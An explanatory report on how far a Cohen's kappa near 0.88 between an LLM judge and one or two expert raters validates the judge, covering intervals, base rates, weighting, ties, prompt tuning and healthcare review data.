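# Validating an LLM judge against a small panel of experts: what a Cohen's kappa near 0.88 from two raters does and does not establish

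## How an LLM judge is checked against human experts

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of AI systems, usually language models. Most judges are used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the task, the answer and marking instructions.

An LLM judge may score a single answer out of ten. It may mark each item on a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, as present or absent, as in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning. Or it may pick the better of two answers to the same question, with or without the option of a tie. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies and found judges that score answers against rubrics, compare pairs of answers, check facts against a reference text, or attach safety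 labels.

Evaluators use LLM judges because open-ended answers have no answer key. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Li and colleagues note that this measures wording, not medical correctness. Experts can assess correctness, but they are slow and expensive. In its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of bodies that evaluate AI, says automatic grading is useful because it can handle large volumes of results and treats different models alike. Rules for checking the grader are still new. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

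### From a sample to the whole benchmark

Suppose the makers of a benchmark have 5,000 answers and want an LLM judge to mark each one pass or fail. They decide on the marking criteria, try a few models and prompts, and choose one combination. They draw a validation set, say 100 of the answers, and ask two specialists in the field to mark it. Neither specialist sees the other's marks or the judge's. The makers use the two sets of marks to form a reference label for each answer. They run the judge on the same 100 answers and compute how often its marks match the reference labels. If the match rate looks good, the judge marks the other 4,900 answers alone, and often answers from systems released later.

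In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an LLM judge scored 480 responses from 0 to 3. The author, an expert in econometrics, re-scored 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores. The two agreed on 45 of the 50 and never differed by more than one point. However, all 50 responses came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, under one prompting condition, and the same model was also the judge.

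Some evaluators use one expert's label as the reference, while others average two experts' scores or take the majority label from a larger panel. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of how AI systems refine hypotheses, two human raters worked independently, using the same prompt as the judge. An error counted as present in the reference label only if both raters had flagged it.

### Cohen's kappa, worked once

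The plainest measure of a match is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can match without reading the answers. If each of them passes half the items at random, they will agree on about half. Chance agreement is the name for this baseline: the raw agreement to expect if two raters kept their own label frequencies but labelled independently. Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the raters got above the baseline, as a share of the distance open to them:

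κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and a κ of 0 is agreement at the chance rate. Take 100 answers and two raters with these marks:

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pass | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Rater 1: fail | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 47 + 47 = 94 of the 100 items, so raw agreement is 0.94. Each rater passes half of the items, so by chance both would pass a given item with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both would fail it with probability 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Counting disagreements gives the same result, because chance would produce 50 and the raters had 6, and 1 − 6/50 = 0.88. The calculation is the same if the two labels are "answer A is better" and "answer B is better" instead of pass and fail.

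A κ of 0.88 can also occur when raw agreement is higher than 94 per cent. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well language models know and coin new Korean words, a judge and one human agreed on 98 per cent of 60 sessions. κ was still 0.88 because one of the two labels was rare, which made chance agreement high.

### Which two raters?

The table does not identify the two raters. They may be two human experts, in which case the kappa measures agreement between humans. Or the judge may have been compared with one expert, or with labels that two experts settled on together.

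If both raters are experts, their κ of 0.88 is not evidence about the judge, because it was calculated without the judge's labels. A judge that passes every answer would match each expert on 50 of the 100 items, which is the chance rate, so its κ with either expert would be 0, while the experts' κ with each other would still be 0.88. The experts' agreement does meet a precondition for validating the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites an older rule from Nenkova and Passonneau that anyone who wants to show that an automatic method approximates human judgements must show that people can give those judgements reliably.

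Agreement between experts also differs from agreement between judges and experts in real data. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and two LLM judges rated emotional-support replies on three qualities. The experts' κ with each other was 0.80 on the quality labelled "Soothe" and only 0.40 on "Endorse". The judges' κ with the mean of the two experts was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three qualities. Using the experts' κ as an estimate of the judges' would therefore overrate the judges on "Soothe" and underrate them on "Endorse". Averaging two experts' ratings removes some of what is peculiar to each, so the mean is easier to match than a single expert's ratings, and the study warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts.

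The judge's κ also depends on which reference label it is compared with. Suppose the table shows two experts' marks, and a judge reproduces the first expert's marks exactly. Its κ is 1.00 with the first expert and 0.88 with the second. Against a strict reference label, under which an answer passes only if both experts passed it, the judge disagrees on 3 items and κ is 0.94.

Some studies avoid this confusion by reporting each comparison separately. *Tiny Moves* gives one figure for agreement between the two humans, one for each human with the judge, and one for the judge with the consensus label. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to κ that can handle more than two raters. In *PRBench*, two experts who graded the same answers had a κ of 0.589 with each other, and the adopted judge's κ with each expert averaged 0.603. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated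 Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three judges with the human consensus on replies to users who show signs of psychosis, and reports κ values from 0.56 to 0.75.

### Where the practice comes from

Setting a judge's agreement with people beside people's agreement with one another became the standard argument for LLM judges in 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and proposed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for human voters. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom the team counted as experts, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Raw agreement on the first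 turn came out as follows:

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
| Two random voters | 33% | 50% |

On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66 per cent of the time when ties were included, compared with 67 per cent agreement between humans. With ties excluded, the figures were 85 and 82 per cent. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge matches human preferences as well as humans match each other. Later validations, including *KoAGE* and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, cite their paper as precedent.

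The result is real, but the best-known figures are the more favourable ones. They leave out ties, which removes more than a third of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and the labellers (859 of 1,343 remain), including every case in which GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. The way agreement is calculated also tends to lower the human–human figure, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched the majority vote 85 per cent of the time and individual labellers matched it 90 per cent of the time, though each labeller's own vote helped to form that majority. Calculating agreement by pairs may also have lowered the expert–expert figure in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), where five experts compared ten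 pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched 68 per cent of the individual expert votes, while two experts matched each other 58 per cent of the time.

Agreement on MT-Bench also rose as the comparison got easier, from about 70 per cent for models of similar strength to nearly 100 per cent where one model was far stronger. None of these figures is corrected for chance. With that correction, agreement with MT-Bench's human votes is much lower, even for newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found κ between 0.38 and 0.51.

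### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings give the same result. Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what they are meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random errors, which change from one rating to the next, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time, reduce validity. A judge can therefore be highly repeatable and still biased. Norman and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen 3 8B, several times on the same pairs and found a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But its verdicts depended heavily on position, and the first answer's win rate differed by 19 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

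Agreement with humans is better evidence than repeatability, but κ does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly lenient or mostly harsh. In the running example, κ would still round to 0.88 if one rater had passed all six disputed answers and the other had failed them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. The judge was wrong on 4.7 per cent of the points, and its κ with the correct marks, calculated from the published error rates, is about 0.90, slightly above the running example. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were there, so more answers reach a given pass mark on its scores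 than on the correct ones.

A judge may also match the labels for the wrong reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed. When an edit changed only the style, the verdict should have stayed the same, and among judges set to a comparable level of stability it did in 94.5 per cent of cases. Other edits changed how far the claim overreached its evidence. These should have changed the verdict but did so in only 31.9 per cent of cases. They also found that predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore reach a fair amount of raw agreement on that benchmark without assessing content.

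Chehbouni and colleagues class a judge's agreement with people as evidence of convergent validity, which means that one measure moves together with another measure of the same thing. This is one of seven aspects of validity they list. Agreement is weak evidence if the human ratings are poor or if the humans and the judge answered different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues found the second problem in studies that used SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at several summaries side by side. Later studies had judges score one summary at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some rewrote the definition of fluency or dropped it.

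Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, add a point from measurement theory: validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular setting, and a judge that did well in one study does not carry its validity into the next. The interpretation that benchmark makers usually want is that the judge's selections can stand in for expert preference, the answer that qualified people in the field would pick, taken over the whole group. Getting there from "these two raters agreed on these items" takes several steps, and κ alone cannot supply most of them:

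1. One of the two raters was the judge.
2. The agreement would come out much the same on another sample of items from the benchmark, which depends on the interval around κ and on the base rates.
3. Other qualified experts would have labelled the items as these ones did. Two colleagues who wrote the rubric together may agree with each other more than the field agrees with them.
4. The labels capture the quality that the benchmark is about, and the judge matches them because of that quality and not because of length or style.
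5. Agreement on the labels carries over to selections. A judge and an expert who both pass two answers may still differ over which is better.
6. The agreement extends to systems and questions outside the validation set, including pairs of closely matched systems, where agreement on MT-Bench was lowest.
7. The disagreements that remain do not favour some systems over others, so that the judge ranks whole systems as the experts would.

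## What the statistics of kappa allow at a value of 0.88

Suppose the two raters in the running example are an LLM judge and one expert. Their κ of 0.88 measures agreement on 100 answers, but the benchmark's makers want to know about agreement on the other 4,900. Another sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different κ. The size of this variation depends mostly on the number of items sampled and on how rare each label is.

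### The interval around 0.88

With chance agreement at 0.50, κ equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so an interval for raw agreement converts directly into one for κ. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval includes every disagreement rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low, with a 2.5 per cent cut-off on each side. For 6 disagreements in 100 answers, the interval runs from 2.2 to 12.6 per cent, which puts raw agreement between 0.874 and 0.978 and κ between 0.75 and 0.96. With 3 disagreements in 50 answers, κ is again 0.88, but its interval runs from 0.67 to 0.97.

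The usual shortcut is a standard error. Cohen's 1960 formula, with pₒ for raw agreement, pₑ for chance agreement and n for the number of items, was

SE(κ) = √[ pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²) ]

Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, corrected it. The old derivation had treated the raters' totals as fixed while letting the cells of the table vary freely, which is contradictory, and it tended to give errors that were too large. The corrected variance is

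Var(κ) = (A + B − C) / (n(1 − pₑ)⁴), where

- A = Σᵢ pᵢᵢ[(1 − pₑ) − (rᵢ + cᵢ)(1 − pₒ)]²
- B = (1 − pₒ)² Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ(cᵢ + rⱼ)²
- C = (pₒpₑ − 2pₑ + pₒ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of items that rater 1 labels i and rater 2 labels j, while rᵢ and cᵢ are the shares of items that rater 1 and rater 2, respectively, label i. In the worked example from 1969, with 200 cases and a κ of 0.429, the correction lowers the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. In the running example, A is 0.1820, B is 0.0002 and C is 0.1681, and both formulas give a standard error of 0.0475 because the labels are evenly split.

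| Items | Disagreements | κ | κ ± 1.96 standard errors | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 250 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

The standard error is misleading when κ is near 1. It produces a symmetric interval, although κ cannot exceed 1 and most of the uncertainty lies below the estimate. It also shrinks as the disagreements in the sample become fewer, and is zero when there are none. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), an LLM judge marked predictive-modelling code and explanations written by 11 models, and one author marked samples of the same responses by hand. On 21 responses from one model, the judge and the author agreed every time about whether the code estimated the right quantity. κ was 1 and its standard error was 0, so the interval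 would be a single point, but by the exact method raw agreement could be as low as 0.84.

Zhang and Coston, who set a benchmark of 0.8, also report two results close to the 50-item example. On another measure, the judge matched the author on 51 of 54 responses in each of two separate samples, giving κ values of 0.877 and 0.886. If chance agreement is held at its observed value, the exact intervals start at about 0.66 and 0.68, so κ could be well below the benchmark in either sample. At this rate of disagreement, and with evenly split labels, raising the lower end above 0.80 takes between 200 and 250 items.

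Bootstrap intervals, which an evaluator obtains by resampling the observed items many times, do not make up for having too few items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that most of them were overconfident in simulations of small evaluations, and advises against them below 100 items. For averages of pass/fail data, it recommends the Wilson score interval, which gives 0.75 to 0.94 for κ in the running example, close to the exact result.

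All these intervals account only for chance in the choice of items. Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that the usual variance formulas leave out variation from the choice of raters.

### Answers that come in groups

The calculations also assume that the items are independent draws from the benchmark, as does the statistical model in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015). Validation sets for LLM judges often break this assumption. A set may contain five systems' answers to each of 20 questions, ten rubric items marked on every answer, or several claims extracted from one document. If the judge and the expert understand the marking instructions for one question differently, they will probably disagree on several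 of the five answers to it, so six disagreements may come from only one or two misunderstandings.

Survey statisticians correct for grouping with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Here, ρ is the correlation in whether the raters disagree on answers to the same question. With five answers per question and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 100 answers carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the corrected interval is slightly wider than the one for 50 items. The ρ of 0.3 is only an illustration, and few validation studies report enough to estimate it. Five answers per question is realistic, though. The main validation sample for the newer models in Zhang and Coston has 105 responses covering five models, seven prompt conditions and three subject areas, or five responses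 for each of 21 prompts.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing one answer per question, or can instead resample whole questions, each with all its answers, and recalculate κ each time. With resampling, the question is the unit of analysis, so 20 questions are a small sample however many answers they have. For a fixed amount of expert time, new questions usually add more information than further answers to old ones.

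### Tuning the judge on the validation set

Evaluators usually run a judge prompt on the labelled answers, look at the disagreements, reword the instructions and try again. If they then report κ on the same answers, it will tend to be too high, because they chose the prompt partly for how well it happened to do on that sample. A wider interval does not correct this bias. Arawjo notes that systems built around LLM judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge with people from the data used to validate it, although machine-learning researchers routinely separate the two.

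Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each of which would agree with the expert on 90 per cent of all answers, with evenly split labels. Every prompt then has a true κ of 0.80, but their measured κ will vary by chance on a sample of 100 answers. If this variation is independent across prompts, the best of the ten will have between five and six disagreements on average, and its κ will be about 0.89. Choosing the best of ten equally good prompts is therefore enough to produce a measured κ near 0.88 when the true value is 0.80.

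Real prompts run on the same model and make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from picking the best one is smaller. But rewriting the instructions after reading the disagreements can fit the prompt to those particular answers, and the calculation leaves that out.

The remedy is to freeze the judge and measure κ on answers that were not used to tune it. Zhang and Coston kept the judge model and final rubric unchanged when they moved to newer models, and chose their main sample before any judge outputs were available. One measure was whether a response claims to estimate the intended quantity. Raw agreement with the author on this measure was 88 per cent, compared with 96 per cent over the earlier samples. This shows that agreement can fall when a fixed judge is applied to new responses. The drop does not measure the effect of tuning, because the newer models' responses may have been harder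 to classify.

### Base rates

In the running example, half the answers pass. If each rater instead passes 90 of the 100 answers and they still agree on 94, they both pass 87 and both fail 7. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67. To reach 0.88 at this base rate, they would have to agree on about 98 answers. One more disagreement in 100 lowers κ by nearly 0.06, compared with 0.02 at an even split.

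The same thing happens with human raters. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives two examples in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients. κ is 0.63 when they see the disease progressing in 37 per cent of patients, and lower when they see it progressing in 80 per cent.

Rare labels also make the interval much wider. The *KoAGE* judge and its human rater can have disagreed on only one of their 60 sessions, and that one disagreement lowers κ from 1 to 0.88. With chance agreement held fixed, the exact interval runs from about 0.36 to almost 1, so there is much less evidence for this 0.88 than for the one in the running example.

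κ can be 0 even when raters almost always agree. Zhang and Coston had the judge and an author mark whether each of 105 responses described its own code accurately. The two agreed on 102, or 97 per cent, but κ was 0 because the judge called every response accurate, while the author found three that were not. When one rater uses a single label throughout, chance agreement equals raw agreement, so κ must be 0. In the same sample, 104 matches on the code itself gave a κ of 0.947, and 95 matches on a third measure gave 0.530. Zhang and Coston kept the judge after looking at raw agreement, label frequencies and the disagreements themselves as well as κ.

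Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers two raters who make independent errors and are equally accurate on both labels. How common each label is affects their κ but not their raw agreement, so the model separates the effect of the items from that of the raters. If the raters agree on 94 per cent of answers, each must be right about 97 per cent of the time. Gwet's formula then gives a κ of 0.88 when half the answers truly fail, 0.73 when a tenth do and 0.23 when one in a hundred does. Erdmann and colleagues give a similar example in which a test that is 95 per cent accurate on both labels has a κ of 0.14 if only 1 per cent of cases are positive.

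A validation set with an artificial balance of labels can therefore inflate κ. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are fails and its makers give the experts 50 passes and 50 fails, these two raters would score 0.88 on the validation set but 0.73 on a random sample of the benchmark. Erdmann and colleagues criticise several methodological papers for recommending balanced samples, and object equally to samples picked for being hard to judge. There is still good reason to oversample fails, because a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten, which is little evidence of how well a judge spots failure. An evaluator who oversamples should report agreement for each label separately, and weight the labels by their frequency in the benchmark when calculating an overall figure. Zhang and Coston reported their 45 deliberately hard cases separately from the main sample.

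### AC1, alpha and the case for kappa

High agreement with a low κ is one of the "paradoxes" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Gwet illustrates it with two raters who assess 125 people for a trait. Both see it in 118, they disagree on 7, and they never agree that it is absent. Raw agreement is 94 per cent, as in the running example, yet κ is −0.02.

Gwet attributes the problem to the chance correction and proposes another coefficient, AC1. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that when at least one of them guesses between two labels, they agree half the time. The share of items involving a guess is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of items given the first label, averaged over the two raters. This is 1 when labels are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all items get the same label. Chance agreement is half of that, 2p(1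 − p), and the rest of the formula is the same as for κ. For the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

The objection to AC1 is that it can be high just because raters agree on the easy label. The teaching text *Reliability and measurement error* has a table in which two radiologists each call five of 200 x-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree on 95 per cent of the x-rays but show no shared ability to find an abnormality.

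| Case | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, half pass | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both raters pass 90 of 100 | 94% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Gwet's 125 people | 94% | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Zhang and Coston's judge and author, 105 responses | 97% | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Radiologists with no shared finding | 95% | −0.03 | 0.95 |

κ is the better guide in the last two rows. A judge that calls everything accurate has an AC1 of 0.97 even though it misses every inaccuracy in the sample. Its κ of 0 reflects the lack of evidence that it can detect inaccuracies, but the sample contains only three, too few to provide much evidence that it can't.

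Defenders of κ can add that the dispute matters little for the running example. Gwet accepts that κ and two older rivals behave reasonably when labels are close to evenly split, and designed AC1 to match them in that case. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates Dₑ from both raters' pooled labels, and it is also 0.88 for the running example.

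A κ of 0.88 also rules out random labelling. If the judge had tossed a coin for each of the 100 answers, the probability of at least 94 matches would be about 1 in 10²¹. For at least 47 matches in 50, it would be about 2 in 100 billion. At moderate base rates, then, κ with an accurate confidence interval is a sound summary of agreement between two raters, as its defenders say. But ruling out random labelling is a low bar, because nobody seriously suspects an LLM judge of it. An evaluator usually wants to distinguish a κ of 0.88 from one of 0.70, which takes a larger sample.

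When one label is much more common than the other, the table of counts is more useful than a second coefficient. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, suggest considering raw agreement, the highest κ that the raters' totals allow, and a κ adjusted for prevalence and bias. With two labels, the adjusted κ is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is therefore 0.88 for any two raters who agree on 94 of 100 items, however rare one label is, and 0.89 for Gwet's 125 people. A reader can calculate all three measures from the four counts in a two-by-two table, and can also see how many of the expert's fails the judge caught.

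### Ordered scales and ties

Cohen's κ treats all disagreements as equally serious. That suits pass/fail scores, but on a scale from 0 to 3, a judge who gives 2 where the expert gave 3 makes a smaller mistake than one who gives 0. Cohen introduced weighted kappa for such scales in 1968. One way to calculate it is to assign each disagreement a penalty, divide the average observed penalty by the average penalty expected by chance, and subtract the result from 1. Linear weights use the number of points between the two scores as the penalty, and quadratic weights use the square of that number.

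The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each score the same 100 answers from 0 to 3, using every score 25 times. They match on 70 answers and differ by one point on the other 30.

| Version of κ | Average penalty observed | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Linear weights | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.88 |

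So two raters can reach a quadratic-weighted κ of 0.88 while disagreeing on almost a third of the answers. One-point differences may average out over a whole benchmark if they go both ways, but they can decide which of two similar answers scores higher. When a paper reports "κ = 0.88" for a rating scale, readers need to know the weights to interpret it.

The simulation study *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal* (Cicchetti and Fleiss) found that valid use of weighted kappa with its corrected standard error requires at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale. An earlier estimate was 200. Meeting the lower minimum allows the statistical test to work but does not guarantee a narrow confidence interval.

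Ties cause a similar ambiguity when raters choose the better of two answers. Suppose an expert and a judge compare 100 pairs as follows:

| | Judge: A better | Judge: tie | Judge: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: A better | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| Expert: tie | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Expert: B better | 2 | 7 | 31 |

If the evaluator drops every pair that either rater called a tie, 66 pairs remain, the raters agree on 62 of them and κ is 0.88. If a tie counts as a third label, raw agreement is 68 per cent, chance agreement is 36 per cent and κ is 0.50. Linear weights, which treat a tie as halfway between A and B, give a κ of 0.63. Dropping ties removes 34 of the 100 pairs, about the share that Zheng and colleagues left out of their better-known MT-Bench figures.

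Each of these treatments has a legitimate use. Dropping ties shows whether the raters choose the same side when both have a clear preference. That is not enough for a benchmark that forces the judge to pick a winner in every pair, because the benchmark also uses the judge's picks on pairs that an expert would call a tie.

### Verbal labels and thresholds

Researchers often call a κ of 0.88 "almost perfect". The phrase comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which labels κ from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and from 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduce the labels to keep their terms consistent. They call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing the paper's main example, in which two neurologists diagnose multiple sclerosis. The exact interval for this report's running example, 0.75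 to 0.96, includes values in both the "substantial" and "almost perfect" bands. Another scheme, quoted by Erdmann and colleagues, labels anything from 0.75 upwards "excellent".

The cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.67 have a different origin. According to Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, computational linguists widely took 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. They trace the argument for 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 observation that in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. He was writing about alpha and studies that correlate variables, and he warned that the disagreement had to be random noise.

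Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, introduced coding errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the remaining 1,000. With random errors, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even when the coders' κ was low. They then made the coders overuse one of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and these errors were scored as correct when they matched the corrupted test labels, so its measured performance was too high. When the true relationship between features and labels was weak, this could happen even with a κ above 0.8 between coders.

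Their experiment concerned training data, so its figures do not transfer to LLM judges. The warning still applies, because LLM judges also make patterned errors, such as the lenient ones Zhu found. Reidsma and Carletta recommend examining the disagreements for patterns, and the running example has only six disagreements to read.

Meeting a κ threshold is also weak justification for running significance tests on a judge's scores. Arawjo simulated studies in which researchers ran such tests without correcting for the judge's errors, and counted how often they found differences that did not exist. On five-point ratings, these false positives were most common when the quadratic-weighted κ between judge and humans was around 0.80 to 0.90, and their rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This may be because a test becomes more likely to detect the remaining bias as random noise falls. With two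 labels and Cohen's κ, higher agreement reduced false positives, but some excess remained.

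## Reviews of published validations: how many experts, and what agreement

A κ from one small study is easier to interpret alongside results from other studies. Two 2026 reviews collected such results in healthcare, where LLM judges are common and qualified raters are expensive.

### Panel sizes

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, searched six databases in June 2025 and January 2026 for English-language work from 2020 onwards. They included studies in which a language model rated the quality, accuracy or safety of AI-generated medical text. Of 11,727 records, 33 qualified, and a search of citations, preprints and proceedings added 16, for a total of 49.

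| Human experts | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

The median number of experts is two across all 49 studies and three among the 36 that used any. The review lists ten studies with exactly two experts and three with one, so validating with two experts is ordinary practice in this field. The largest panels, 262 physicians for HealthBench and 49 clinicians for MedHELM, are exceptions.

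The "none" row probably overstates the number of studies without experts. The review names 12 of the 13 studies in that row, but lists the number of experts as "not specified" for seven of them. The median of three is therefore the safer figure to quote.

Not all these experts labeled the same items as the judge. Some wrote reference answers, and others reviewed a sample of the judge's output afterwards without scoring each item, so their reviews cannot be used to calculate κ. The experts ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience, and six studies did not report credentials.

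Fewer studies tested for bias than used expert panels. Of the 49 studies, 36 reported no bias tests, and only three checked whether the order of the answers affected the verdict. Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a judge and the system it marks may share gaps in knowledge, especially if they come from the same model family. They add that standard agreement figures cannot reveal these gaps, which is too strong when the comparison is with experts. A clinician who spots a wrong dose that both models missed will disagree with the judge, and κ will fall. However, a sample of 50 or 100 answers may contain few or no such errors.

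The review sets no minimum panel size. It recommends adding experts until each new one changes the agreement figure by less than, say, 0.05. A study with two experts can measure only one such change.

### Agreement between judges and experts

Li, Li and colleagues, whose review covers 134 studies, searched five databases for work from January 2023 to February 2026 with phrases such as "LLM-as-a-judge" in the title or abstract. They included original research in English that used an LLM judge on a clinical or healthcare task. Some of these studies compared the judge with human experts, and the review plots three measures of agreement:

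| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's κ | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

A κ of 0.88 is thus the highest of the ten. (The review's discussion mentions a κ of 0.93, but its results contain no such value.)

The raw agreement of 0.83 and the κ of 0.78 come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them does not show how much the correction for chance matters. With two equally common labels, raw agreement of 0.83 corresponds to a κ of 0.66, and a κ of 0.78 requires raw agreement of 0.89. One study, on conversations and summaries for patients leaving hospital, reports both measures for the same data, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59. Li, Li and colleagues use this study to illustrate what happens when one label dominates. But the two figures imply chance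 agreement of about 0.51, which two labels in nearly equal numbers would also produce, so a drop of this size is normal even when neither label dominates.

κ also varies widely for the same judge. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. GPT-4o, the judge behind the 0.88, agreed less well with people on mental-health prompts.

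### The study behind the 0.88

The highest value comes from Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, a benchmark of how well AI models assess the technical quality of medical images. In one part, a model describes the faults in a scan and concludes that it is good, that it is usable or that it should be rejected. In another, it compares two images. GPT-4o scores the description 0, 1 or 2 on each of four dimensions, and the team compared these scores with radiologists' assessments.

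The κ of 0.88 therefore measures agreement between the judge and the experts. The review's plot shows an interval and the number of items for each κ, but its data sheet has no field for the number of raters, so readers of the plot cannot tell whether the top value is based on two radiologists or ten.

The judge's task was also narrower than assessing medical image quality. Three specialists had annotated each item independently, then settled their differences by discussion or, rarely, by vote to produce a reference answer. On three of the four dimensions, the judge scored how well a description fit that reference answer. On the fourth, it scored whether the description's reasoning was consistent with its conclusion. The specialists had already done the hard part, finding the fault in the image, so agreement on this task is weak evidence about a judge that has to assess answers without a reference.

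The review lists the figure as Cohen's κ but does not say whether it is weighted, which matters on a three-point scale. If two raters use the three scores equally often and differ by one point on 16 per cent of the items, their quadratic-weighted κ is 0.88 but their unweighted κ is 0.76. A single κ for the whole protocol could also hide large differences in agreement between dimensions. Scores for consistency cluster near the maximum. When the models described single images, one averaged 1.977 out of 2 for consistency, so at least 97 per cent of its scores must have been 2. No model averaged more than 1.12 for preciseness in the same task.

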